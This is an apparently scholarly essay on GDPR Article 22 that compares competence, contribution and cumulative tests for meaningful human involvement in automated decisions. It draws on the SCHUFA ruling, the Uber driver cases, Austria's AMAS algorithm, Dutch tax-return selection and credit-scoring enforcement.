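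The man at the bank is in a harder position because his bank calculates its own recommendation. The CJEU tied the gap in protection to a situation with "three stakeholders", and his bank could argue that there is no gap when one company holds all the information. But if the recommendation were only preparatory and the employee's click counted as involvement, he would have no secure right to an explanation from anyone. Pikamäe also thought it made no essential difference whether a lender did the scoring itself or delegated it. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies.

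Even where the ruling applies, a score's determining role does not necessarily mean that no person contributed to the decision. The phrase "almost all cases" refers to how often low scores and refusals coincide, not to whether anyone assessed the applicants. A lender whose staff studied every application with a low score, and found good reasons to refuse nearly all of them, would produce the same figure, so a court that looked only at the figure could mistake that lender for one that rubber-stamps refusals. The Wiesbaden court's remark about profitable investments is more informative because it suggests that reasons in the applicant's favour carried no weight, but the CJEU did not repeat it.

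### A broad "decision" and the word "solely"

Before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* for a broad reading of "decision", partly to avoid tests of human involvement altogether. Their example is a research tool that finds similar past cases for an official who decides on welfare benefits. Most commentators would ask whether the official's part in the final decision was meaningful. Davis and Schwemer object that this assumes a process contains only one relevant decision, the one at the end.

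Davis and Schwemer find nothing in the wording of Article 22(1) that limits it to final decisions. Recital 71 mentions measures and recruiting practices, so the legislators evidently had more in mind than formal rulings. The article is meant to protect people's rights when organisations process their data automatically, and they think it absurd to remove that protection because a person plays some part in the process, however inconsequential. They expected the CJEU to close this gap in protection, as it tends to interpret data protection law in favour of data subjects. On their view, a recommendation, ranking or score that leads to a particular result for someone can itself be a decision. The CJEU later used several of the same arguments, including those based on the recital, the article's protective purpose and the gap in protection.

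Proponents of the contribution test raise an obvious objection to it themselves. Courts presume that every word in a law has a function, but the word "solely" seems superfluous if Article 22 can apply even when a person took a meaningful part in the final decision.

Davis and Schwemer reply that a decision with human input still falls outside Article 22. The official makes the final decision, but a computer may have made an earlier one without any human input, and the article applies to that earlier decision. The word "solely" still separates the decisions in a process that a machine makes alone from those to which a person contributes.

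The reply leaves the word with some meaning, but much less. Nearly every computer-assisted decision contains some step that the computer performs alone. On this reading, most of these decisions still fall outside Article 22 because the automated step must itself significantly affect the person. Davis and Schwemer consider this an advantage because controllers would no longer have to ask whether human involvement was "meaningful", a requirement they say the Working Party did not justify. They argue that when human input is small, the automated part contributes correspondingly more to the data subject's position.

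This does not seem to avoid the question. To determine how strongly a recommendation affected someone, a court has to find out what the official did with it. If she examined the case and might well have decided otherwise, the recommendation mattered less than if she passed it on unread. The court would therefore still have to assess her contribution, but as part of its analysis of effects. The CJEU also discussed the lender's reliance on the score under that heading.

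The drafting history strengthens the objection, because the legislators did not adopt the proposal to cover "predominantly" automated profiling as well. If a score that lenders usually follow counts as a solely automated decision, the law covers much of what the legislators left out. Davis and Schwemer could answer that the proposal concerned the final decision, whereas their reading covers only the earlier output. That difference matters for SCHUFA, because a separate company has to answer for the score, but it largely disappears when a bank uses its own software and is responsible for both steps.

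Their use of Advocate General Pikamäe's opinion is also doubtful. He called the lender's part purely formal, but they write that he treated the score as a decision even though the lender's human input could reasonably count as "meaningful". His opinion therefore does not show that a score remains a decision when a reviewer really assesses the case.

### The argument for the contribution test

The contribution test does not depend on the broad reading of "decision". A data subject can apply it to the bank's final refusal by relying on the words "based on", because an unused power is not a ground for a decision. Pikamäe also looked at grounds when he asked whether automated processing was the only element that justified the lender's conduct.

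The employee's decision not to object to the recommendation can be a judgment about the applicant, as the bank might argue, but only if she looked at something that could have given her a reason to object. An experienced reviewer who glances through a file and notices nothing unusual may have made such a judgment. If the employee saw only the word "refuse", we learn nothing about the applicant from her silence.

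The data subject next argues from the purpose of the rule. The CJEU said that Article 22 protects people against the particular risks of automated processing, including discriminatory effects. Recital 71 also mentions inaccurate data. An employee who could notice an outdated debt protects the applicant only if she checks.

But people who do check can still make mistakes. A reviewer with automation bias may read the whole file and still accept the software's conclusion, and an untrained colleague who misreads a bank statement makes the decision worse. The premise therefore shows why protection requires an assessment, but not that any assessment is enough, so the data subject has reason to ask for a competent reviewer as well.

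Article 5(2) of the GDPR also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, a duty the CJEU repeated in the SCHUFA judgment. The bank also designs the procedure and keeps the records, so if it wants to rely on its employee's involvement, it seems fair to expect evidence of what she did.

Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human really made a decision. This is a serious problem for the contribution test. A log can show that an employee opened a document for two minutes, but not what she thought about it. A written reason is better evidence, although an employee can pick one from a menu without reading the file. Trials with planted errors may show how a group of reviewers usually works, but not how one of them reached a particular past decision. It is easier to prove that the competence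 test is met, largely because this does not require proof of what the person contributed.

Controllers can also complain that the test is vague. "Helped to determine" has no fixed meaning, and a bank has to decide in advance how to treat thousands of applications. Article 22 already contains vague terms, such as "similarly significantly", and adding another does not make the bank's position easier. A cautious bank could treat every doubtful decision as solely automated, but this works only if one of the exceptions is available, which is far from certain.

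The contribution test is vague partly because it has no threshold. Lawyers have used quite different formulas for how much weight the machine's output must have. Apart from the wording of Article 22(1), the formulas in the table come from the SCHUFA case, which concerned when an earlier score counts as a decision, or from readings of that case.

| Source | Weight of the automated output | Human part that may still leave Article 22 applicable |
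|---|---|---|
| Wording of Article 22(1) | The decision is based "solely" on it | None that supplies a ground for the decision |
| Pikamäe | It is the only element justifying the lender's approach | Taking part without any influence on the result |
| CJEU | The lender "draws strongly" on it and it plays a determining role | Occasional departures from the score |
| De Cooman and Dejaer | The lender relies on it "(quasi-)exclusively" | Very little |
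| Laux and Ruschemeier | The final decision rests decisively on it | Formal and substantive powers to decide |

For the bank's own refusal, the word "solely" and the rejection of "predominantly" both point to a low threshold. One reason of the employee's own is enough if the result depended on it, even if the software's recommendation carried more weight. Nobody has to calculate what percentage of the decision was human. But the reason must be relevant to the question being decided. An employee who only checks that the applicant has signed the form has not assessed whether he can repay the loan.

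The hardest reviewer to classify is one who rightly agrees with the software. Suppose the software recommends refusing an application, and the employee reads the file and refuses it. It helps to ask whether she would still have refused if the software had recommended approving the same application. If so, the decision rests partly on her own assessment, although the outcome is the same as it would have been without her. If she would have approved it instead, she was following the software, even if she read every page.

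She may have a good reason to follow it. Perhaps she has learned that the software predicts repayment better than she does and has decided never to depart from it. SCHUFA's representative made a similar point at the hearing, saying that lenders benefit from credit agencies' experience and competence. Always following the software can be a sensible policy, but it is based on a judgment about the software, and only the software has evaluated the applicant. Under the contribution test, the decision to refuse him is therefore solely automated. A critic could object that the law then penalises the bank for relying on the more accurate predictor, but the bank may continue to do so if it can rely on an exception in Article 22(2) and gives the applicant access to a person who will examine his case.

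## Cases in which the two tests give different answers

Someone involved in a decision may have the power to change it, make a real contribution to it, both, or neither. The competence test and the contribution test give different answers for two of these four combinations. Only one counts as human involvement under the cumulative test, which requires both power and judgment. The table sorts six cases by combination. Two cases appear in two cells each, because the person deals with some data subjects or some steps and leaves the rest to the machine.

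| | Real contribution | No real contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the decision | Human involvement under all three tests: an expert who reads every file and always agrees; a reviewer who sees only refusals or only approvals, for the people whose files she reads; an official who checks people an algorithm selected, for the result of the check | Human involvement under the competence test only: a reviewer with full powers who approves everything |
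| No power to change the decision | Human involvement under the contribution test only: a clerk whose own assessment feeds the model | Human involvement under none of the tests: a manager who set the cut-off score and sees no files; the reviewer who sees only refusals or only approvals, for everyone else; the official, for the selection itself |

### Power and judgment in different hands

The bank employee who clicks "confirm" on every file has full powers as a reviewer. The wording of a legal test can easily include her by accident. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) concludes from the SCHUFA judgment and national decisions that the question is now whether a person has the "substantive capacity and procedural opportunity" to depart from the machine's result. The employee has both, so she would count on these words alone. Elsewhere, Mike also requires the person to genuinely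 evaluate the output, which she does not do.

Suppose a credit specialist reads every file in full, reaches her own conclusion and finds each time that the software recommended the same result. She could have decided otherwise, and would have if a file had given her reason to. Her involvement counts under all three tests. According to Mike, however, the legal scholar Sarra regards a decision as solely automated unless the controller can show that a person intervened in it specifically and materially, in a way that would have altered the outcome. On a strict reading, the bank could never show this for the specialist. It would need an exception under Article 22(2) even though she had examined each applicant and agreed with the software.

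Sarra's words can also be read as requiring only the kind of intervention that could change the result. On that reading, the specialist's work qualifies. The standard also holds that general monitoring of a system is not enough and that the controller bears the burden of proof, and neither of these parts depends on changed outcomes.

Suppose a bank clerk interviews every loan applicant and rates from one to five how safe it would be to lend to them. The software combines her rating with the applicant's income and debts, and the bank sends out the result automatically. She cannot change the result and may never learn what it was. But if the software refuses a man she rated two, and would have approved him if she had rated him four, her assessment helped to determine the decision. The contribution test, as defined so far, treats this as human involvement, while the competence test does not.

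England's exam regulator, Ofqual, relied on a similar argument in 2020. The pandemic had stopped school exams, so Ofqual used a statistical model to award grades, and teachers supplied rankings of their pupils. Ofqual argued that this human input kept the model outside Article 22. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* objects that virtually all real systems use human-generated inputs in some form, so Ofqual's reading would leave Article 22 very little scope. The question became moot when Ofqual dropped the model after widespread criticism.

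The objection works well against an input such as a typed-in salary, which involves no assessment. It works less well against the clerk and the teachers, who judged individuals and whose judgments could be decisive. But none of them judged the result. A teacher who ranked a pupil third in the class did not consider whether the model's grade for that pupil was right, and could not have changed it if it was wrong. Here the contribution test needs a condition from the competence test, that the person whose assessment counts must be able to reject the machine's result.

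The manager has even less contact with the people affected. She decides that the bank will refuse everyone who scores below 60, and the software applies her rule. A man who scores 58 would have received his loan if she had set the limit at 55, so her judgment changed the outcome in his case. But she has only assessed how much risk the bank should accept, and has no view on whether he can repay.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment software under the UK's version of the rule, reaches the same result for hiring managers and psychologists who help to configure a scoring model. Its reason is that design takes place long before any decision about a real person and so cannot directly influence a specific outcome. This is not quite right for a cut-off score, which changes the outcome for everyone near it. A better reason is that nobody assessed the individual data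 subject, and the contribution test should therefore require such an assessment.

The competence test leaves open whether a case must reach the person with the power to change the decision before it takes effect. A bank's lending manager may have the authority to make an exception for any applicant and the expertise to know when she should. If that were enough, any bank with a competent head of lending could avoid Article 22. Her authority and expertise should count only if the applicant's file reaches her before the refusal takes effect.

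### A decision can be automated for some people and not for others

In the cases so far, each person has treated all files alike. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined multi-stage profiling, in which a case passes through several steps, some automated and some manual. Human involvement can then vary "by stages or by particular decision outcomes" (quoted in Davis and Schwemer).

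Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. Its software approves 700 immediately, and a competent reviewer reads the 300 that it would refuse. Article 22 gives each data subject a right concerning decisions about him or her, so it makes little sense to ask whether the bank's lending as a whole is solely automated. The reviewer assesses the 300 cases and can change their results, but nobody reviews the other 700, however carefully she reads the files she is given. Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, puts first among its five complications the possibility that a controller adds human input to a process but still leaves some people without its protection.

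The wording of Article 22 also covers people who get the loan they asked for. The parallel rule for police and criminal justice authorities refers to "adverse" legal effects, and the GDPR does not. Binns and Veale infer from this that Article 22 applies to significant effects "regardless of their valence" (reported in Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise looks at whether a type of decision could significantly affect people, whatever its effect in a particular case. Approved applicants may also have reason to question a decision, for instance if the software offers a smaller sum or a higher interest rate than a person would have.

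Public authorities already automate approvals and leave other cases to officials. The rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, provide for automatic authorisation if database checks and risk rules produce no hit. If there is a hit, officials in a national unit decide. Palmiotto writes that Norway's immigration directorate automates only favourable decisions on family immigration and citizenship. These authorities need an exception under Article 22 to automate approvals, but their refusals fall outside the article if officials really assess the applications.

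In the opposite arrangement, a person reads only the files of people the software favours, and nobody reviews the others. The ICO found this in recruitment. Employers said that their hiring managers looked at candidates' scores and chose manually whom to take further, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though she enters them herself. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

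The competence test cannot distinguish between the two groups in the case study, because the manager has the same powers over red and green candidates. The contribution test can, but only if a court applies it to each candidate. If the court asked whether she contributed to the hiring round as a whole, it would count the hours she spent on the green candidates and miss what happened to the red ones. If the software had rejected the red candidates without showing them to her, there would have been no human involvement in their cases under any of the three tests.

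A mixed process also affects what the controller has to tell people. The bank with 1,000 applicants must inform people about automated decision-making when it collects their data. It does not yet know which of them its software will approve by itself, so the only safe course is to inform all of them.

### Officials who see only the people an algorithm selected

Palmiotto distinguishes three uses of automation that fall between supporting officials and replacing them. She bases these on Derya Ozkul's survey of systems in European migration and asylum administration, most of which left some part of the process to people.

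In automated triage, software sorts cases for officials. The UK's scheme for EU residents after Brexit had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, and software assigned them to caseworkers based on the caseworkers' skills and experience. In automated suspicion, software picks out people for investigation. Since 2019 the UK Home Office has used a tool to detect sham marriages, which sorts engaged couples into green and red categories. A red result could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. In automated evidence, an official uses the software's output to establish a fact. Germany's immigration authority has software that estimates an asylum seeker's dialect from a recording, for example as 60% Levantine Arabic, and adds the result to the file.

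Palmiotto places all three uses outside Article 22 because officials make the decisions. The cumulative test usually gives the same answer for the final decision, though cases involving automated evidence can be harder than they look. An official may study everything in an asylum file except the dialect estimate, which she has no means of checking. She has power and exercises judgment, but if the case depends on where the applicant comes from, the estimate may already have determined the outcome.

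In automated suspicion, an official decides freely, but only about people an algorithm selected. Her final decision passes both tests, even though no one assessed the selection. The data subject can object to the selection under Article 22 only if it is itself a decision and affects him significantly. Binns and Veale describe two complications that reflect this difficulty. It is unclear where in a process the decision lies, and earlier automated steps can rule out later outcomes despite human input.

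The UK's visa streaming tool illustrates the second danger. From 2015 to 2020 it sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave more scrutiny to the applicants it rated riskier. The Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to Palmiotto, applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and had a higher chance of refusal. Even an official who judges each file honestly can find more problems in the files she examines more closely.

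In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different public bodies to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed with the claimants that a risk report affected a person significantly, though it had no legal effect. The court gave no opinion on whether SyRI met the definition in Article 22, and weighed the effect under the right to private life instead.

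### The Dutch dispute over tax returns and benefit claims

In April 2024 the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens whether the automated selection of tax returns and benefit claims required additional legislation. The subject was sensitive because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of families fell into debt after a system assessed them for risk. Palmiotto points out that the system did not itself make the decisions.

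The tax administration runs every return through selection rules. If a return triggers none of them, the computer issues the tax assessment by itself. If it triggers one, an official may examine it by hand. Many of the rules rest on generalisations, for instance that first-time homeowners often make mistakes.

In its advice of October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treated the choice whether to select a return as a decision based on profiling. The rules profile everybody, including the people they rate as low risks. The authority reads "decision" as any choice by a system that has consequences for a person, so the condition about effects is the main limit on Article 22. Palmiotto reads the term more narrowly and does not regard automated suspicion as a decision.

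A taxpayer whose return triggers no rule receives a solely automated assessment, which has legal effect. Dutch law lets public bodies make such decisions as long as they are not based on profiling. The authority thought the assessments met this condition because the selection rules do not influence the amount, which the computer bases on the return and other facts on record. General administrative law provides the safeguards, including reasons and a way to contest the assessment. The argument is convincing for the amount, but it helps less if the taxpayer forgot a deduction, since nobody will read the return and notice. The authority wrote that automated systems should also look for mistakes that people make to their own disadvantage.

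If an official who knows how the selection rule works examines the return, the assessment falls outside Article 22. He at least checks whether the assumption behind the selection is true in this case, for example whether this home owner made a mistake.

Selection can also have consequences apart from the assessment. In the authority's view, extra questions, a delay or even a full audit of a small business do not normally affect someone significantly. The effect is significant, however, if one selection leads to full checks year after year, if the administration automatically passes the risk label on to other bodies, or if the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit. Such consequences reach people before any official has judged whether they are justified, and the authority considered them unlawful without a specific law.

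The authority thus checks whether a person assessed the case between the automated choice and its consequences. This gives courts a practical approach when it is unclear which step is the decision. They can ask at each step whether a serious consequence reached the data subject before anyone had assessed his case.

In January 2025 a member of parliament, Ergin, asked how this advice compared with the SCHUFA judgment and whether the European interpretation was stricter. State secretary Struycken replied for the government in a letter of 6 March, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). He saw no sign that the authority was less strict than the CJEU, and wrote that both start from the same rules and require meaningful involvement. To explain meaningful involvement, he repeated the authority's requirement that the official understand the automated process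 and be able to judge the selection.

Struycken's reply describes what an official must be able to do, which is a competence test. It does not address how strongly officials rely on the selection in practice, although the SCHUFA judgment concerned how strongly lenders in fact relied on a score. An official could understand a selection rule perfectly and still correct nearly every return it picks out without examining any of them. He would satisfy Struycken's description, although the selection would in practice determine the result.

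The authority's advice is stricter than this summary of it, because the authority expects the official to check whether the assumption is true of the taxpayer. If he does, the selection rule determines only whose return he reads, and the facts he finds determine the assessment. This differs from a credit score that lenders follow in almost all cases. The authority said that it had not investigated whether Dutch officials work this way in practice.

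### What the cumulative test repairs

The competence test gives the wrong answer about the reviewer who approves everything, and more training or authority would not correct this, because she already has both. The contribution test gives the wrong answer about the clerk, because it does not require anyone to be able to reject the machine's result. Combining the two tests resolves both cases but does not settle whose decision, or which step, a court should examine. The full cumulative test has to specify both. Human involvement counts if, before a decision significantly affects a data subject, someone who is able to change it forms her own view of that person's case, and the result depends on her view.

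Under this wording, the expert who always agrees passes, because the bank would have decided differently if she had disagreed. The manager fails because she has no opinion about any applicant. A court would examine the red candidates separately from the green ones, and the selection of a tax return separately from the assessment that follows.

The test gives an awkward result when an organisation divides the work. Suppose an analyst studies each loan file and recommends a result, and a director with the power to decide signs whatever she proposes. Neither of them has both the power and a view of the case. Yet it would be odd to call a refusal solely automated when a person examined the applicant and the bank acted on her conclusion. The Dutch authority's draft guidance accepts that a team can share a review, which suggests that a court can treat the two as one reviewer, provided that the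 director would depart from the software's result when the analyst advises it. The clerk has no director to act on her advice. Her rating goes to the software, which combines it with other data to produce its own result.

A controller can still object that if the clerk's judgment helped to produce the refusal, the refusal does not seem to be based "solely" on automated processing. The best answer is that her rating is part of the data the software processes, like a payment record that a shop employee entered. This answer is persuasive when the rating is one factor among many. It is strained if the software always follows her rating and adds only a check that the applicant is an adult. But in that case the clerk in effect decides who gets a loan, and she should pass the cumulative test as well, even if the software is the decision-maker under the bank's procedure.

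The cumulative test, which requires both competence and contribution, brings more decisions under Article 22 than either test alone. Any decision that passes it also passes the other two, but a decision that passes only one of them fails it. A bank that has to meet the cumulative test will therefore need an exception more often, and it must prove both what its reviewer could do and what she did. The test also does not specify how much of a case the reviewer has to judge for herself. This is the difficulty with the asylum official, who weighs everything except the one estimate that matters.

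## What courts and data protection authorities have asked

A controller may have to prove both what its human reviewer could do and what the reviewer did. National courts and data protection authorities have differed on which of the two they ask about. Their approach depended largely on whether the system was already in use when they examined it and on who had to explain the reviewer's role.

Before the SCHUFA judgment, courts and data protection authorities often looked at the organisation around the reviewer. A 2022 survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, of more than 70 rulings, decisions and opinions on automated decisions under the GDPR found that they considered the whole setting of a decision, including the organisation's structure, reporting lines and staff training. These facts mostly concern what a reviewer is able to do, and a controller can describe them without knowing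 how reviewers handled any particular file.

### Uber's risk team and four drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments in cases between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. Their claim to a full explanation depended largely on whether the companies had made solely automated decisions about them, so the court had to decide what counted as one.

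Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts because of alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes how Uber said it made these decisions. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information to confirm fraud or rule it out.

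For three of the drivers, the court held that the decision was based solely on automated processing. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the court regarded the human reviews as only symbolic.

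The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before deactivating the account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

The competence test cannot explain why the results differed, because nothing in BDK Advokati's account suggests that the employees had more authority or better training when they dealt with the fourth driver. For each driver, the court asked what the employees had added, which is the contribution test. Uber lost on the other three because it could not show what the employees had done with the files, not because the court found that they had ignored them. A written note of the employees' reasons might have changed the result.

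An interview is imperfect evidence of a contribution. An employee may interview a driver after she has already made up her mind, or review the trip records carefully without speaking to the driver at all. The court's reliance on the interview is also slightly odd because Article 22(3) treats the chance to express a view as a safeguard for people subject to solely automated decisions. But a driver may be able to explain a suspicious detour that the software cannot, which gives the employee evidence of her own to weigh.

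The other two judgments deal less with reviewers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that drivers in the second Uber case asked about the systems that matched them with passengers and set prices in advance, and about their average ratings. The Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The court classified several of these processes as automated decisions. WageIndicator's list of legal questions in the Ola case includes whether the decisions had legal consequences for the drivers or otherwise significantly affected them. When software allocates a ride by itself, there is no reviewer whose powers or conduct a court could examine, so the dispute is about the decision's effects instead.

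Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, that the drivers won most of the information they had asked for. Uber did not fully comply. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay.

### Three Austrian rulings on the same counsellors

Austrian courts have examined one group of reviewers, counsellors at the public employment service (AMS), three times. The facts appear in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof). AMS had developed an algorithm, AMAS, that used ten kinds of data, including age, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and previous employment, to calculate how likely a jobseeker was to work for a certain number of days within a given period. It then placed the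 person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. AMS planned to require counsellors to use the algorithm from January 2021.

The groups mattered because AMS wanted to give the most support to people with medium prospects, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports in *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* that people in the lowest group could still receive 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

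The counsellors had considerable powers. Under an internal guideline, they were to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision themselves. They could consider motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which AMAS did not take into account. AMS gave them a script assuring jobseekers that a counsellor's assessment always counted for more than the computer's. Counsellors could not change the calculation, but they could add their own classification if they doubted the result.

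The Austrian data protection authority nevertheless banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021, unless AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that the guideline left the final decision to the counsellors, but objected that nobody outside AMS could enforce an internal guideline and that some counsellors might still rely on the profile alone. AMS had also shortened its consultations, which the authority thought made counsellors more likely to adopt the result routinely.

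In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that AMAS was only a source of information because the counsellors made the final decision. It cited the guideline, the instructions and the training. The court applied an almost pure competence test, since it asked what the counsellors had the power and the instructions to do.

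The court declined to consider whether shorter consultations would lead to rubber-stamping. It said that it had to decide only whether the system was lawful, and that the controller's duty to make sure people use it properly was a separate matter. On this view, a counsellor who adopts every result is misusing a lawful system. But if an employer gives counsellors too little time to question the results, the way it has organised the work causes the rubber-stamping.

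The authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment before ruling. On 21 December 2023, it set the lower court's decision aside. It held that AMAS could be an automated decision even though counsellors had the final say, because the lender in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The court said that separating the human decision from the calculation might be a pure formality. Counsellors' training and instructions might justify assuming that they did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but AMAS could still play the determining role in how they classified people. The lower court had not established what else counsellors took into account and to what extent, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for a hearing.

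Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, connect the SCHUFA case to this one. The Austrian court also went further, because AMS both ran the algorithm and employed the counsellors, whereas SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. The man whose own bank calculated the recommendation to refuse him could therefore cite the Austrian ruling if the bank argued that SCHUFA applies only to outside credit agencies. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but a supreme court made it on much the same argument.

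The ruling also requires more than the contribution test, which a counsellor can satisfy with a single reason of their own. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof wanted to know how much the other factors weighed, since AMAS could be decisive even when counsellors considered something else. Comparing these weights is close to asking whether a decision was "predominantly" automated, a word the EU legislators left out. Treating the calculation as a separate decision does little to remove this difficulty, because AMS was responsible for both steps.

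The Supreme Administrative Court agreed with AMS that employment law allowed it to process the data, including health data. But the court found nothing in the employment service's statute that authorised solely automated decisions and laid down safeguards, as Article 22(2) requires. If AMAS played the determining role, AMS would have needed another legal basis, and the lower court had not examined whether one existed.

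On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of AMS. PPC Land quotes its conclusion that the counsellors' part was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". A personal interview always came before the assessment. Counsellors were trained to judge job prospects independently, could read an explanation of each classification and could ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the result in each case, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. AMS tracked these corrections so it could step in if counsellors routinely accepted the results.

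In 2020 the court had treated the counsellors' final say as sufficient, but it no longer did. It asked whether AMAS would play a decisive part in practice, although it answered mainly from training, rules and controls. Some of those controls concern conduct, such as monitoring that could catch counsellors who never changed the system's output. The Polish monitoring, by contrast, discouraged changes. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that counsellors would do so despite clear guidelines and controls.

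This was a prediction about how counsellors would behave. AMS had run a pilot from the end of 2018, but the court's reasons, as reported by PPC Land, include no override rate from it, and compulsory use never began. A strict contribution test could not have been conclusive, because there were no decisions from regular operation to examine. The court could judge only whether the arrangements made a real assessment likely, and the evidence for AMS on that question was fairly strong.

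Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not permit an ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one. The victory was of little use to AMS because, VOL.AT reports, it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a loss of around 2.5 million euros, and its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the project. AMS needed five years and three rulings to learn its legal position, which the competence test is supposed to let controllers know in advance.

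### Credit scores since the SCHUFA judgment

A credit score counts as a decision if the credit agency's customer draws strongly on it. Disputes about scores therefore depend on how the customer's staff, whom the agency does not employ, used the score, and applicants rarely know this.

LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, addressed this gap with a presumption in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). It held that if a business pays for an agency's services, courts may presume that the score decisively influenced the business's decision, even though the business formally makes that decision. Evidence to the contrary can rebut the presumption.

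The presumption helps applicants a great deal, but payment is weak evidence of influence. A landlord may buy a score and then choose a tenant based mainly on an interview and a previous landlord's reference. The best reason for the presumption is that businesses can explain their own decisions more easily than applicants can. However, the agency may have to rebut it, and needs its customer's cooperation to learn how the decision was made. Proof that the customer's staff had the power to ignore the score would probably not be enough to rebut the presumption, which concerns the score's actual influence.

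Austria's data protection authority had much better evidence in Datenschutzbehörde (2025), its September 2025 decision on the credit agency KSV1870. In October 2023, a man used a switching service to apply to an energy supplier for electricity and gas. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his creditworthiness. The supplier had automatically requested a score from KSV1870, where a higher score means a greater risk. The man said his score was 403, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

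The supplier admitted that no person took part in the refusal, and the authority added that nobody could have checked the documents, looked up the score, decided and written a message in one minute. Such a short interval can rule out a human assessment, but a longer one would not prove that a person assessed the application. The supplier failed both the competence test and the contribution test because no file reached anyone with the power to accept the applicant before the refusal took effect.

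KSV1870 argued that it only supplied information and had no power over the supplier's decision. The authority examined how the supplier had used the score and found that it was a decisive criterion for the refusal, if not the only one. KSV1870 had therefore made an automated decision itself by calculating and sending the score. KSV1870 also argued that it had produced the score before the SCHUFA judgment. This made no difference, because the CJEU's interpretation applies from the time the law took effect unless the CJEU limits it. An organisation therefore cannot expect protection for having relied on a more lenient reading of Article 22 before December 2023.

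The two companies fared differently under the exceptions. KSV1870 had no contract with the complainant, no consent from him and no law authorising the decision, so the authority held that its scoring was unlawful. It prohibited the agency from calculating his scores for automated decisions without his consent. The ban covers only the complainant, as noyb (2025), the digital rights organisation that represented him, also noted.

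The authority considered the supplier's refusal lawful because automation was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. At half an hour each, even 6,000 manual checks would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees, which the authority thought economically unreasonable. It also thought asking new customers to pay in advance would probably make the supplier less competitive.

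The calculation assumes that staff would have to check every application. The supplier could instead have let its software accept people with good scores and had staff check only the applications it was about to refuse. That would probably have taken far fewer hours, and the Article 29 Working Party's strict reading of "necessary" seems to call for such a comparison. The authority also found that the supplier had respected the right to human intervention, because the man could present his case afterwards and the supplier then offered him a different tariff. But by the time the offer came in January 2024, he had signed a less favourable contract with a competitor. Human review before the refusal would have helped him more than review almost three months later.

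The decision gives credit agencies a reason to care how their customers' staff review scores. If the supplier's staff had assessed the man's circumstances and treated the score as one factor among several, KSV1870 could have argued that its score was not decisive. KSV1870 cannot ensure such a review through its own training or job descriptions, because the reviewers work for its customers.

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in 2025. The company's software had refused credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when customers asked about them. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* presents this decision and the Austrian one as enforcement of the SCHUFA judgment. The Hamburg case is simpler than SCHUFA on human involvement because the company's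 own software refused the applications and no one reviewed the refusals before they reached the applicants. The company would therefore have failed either test.

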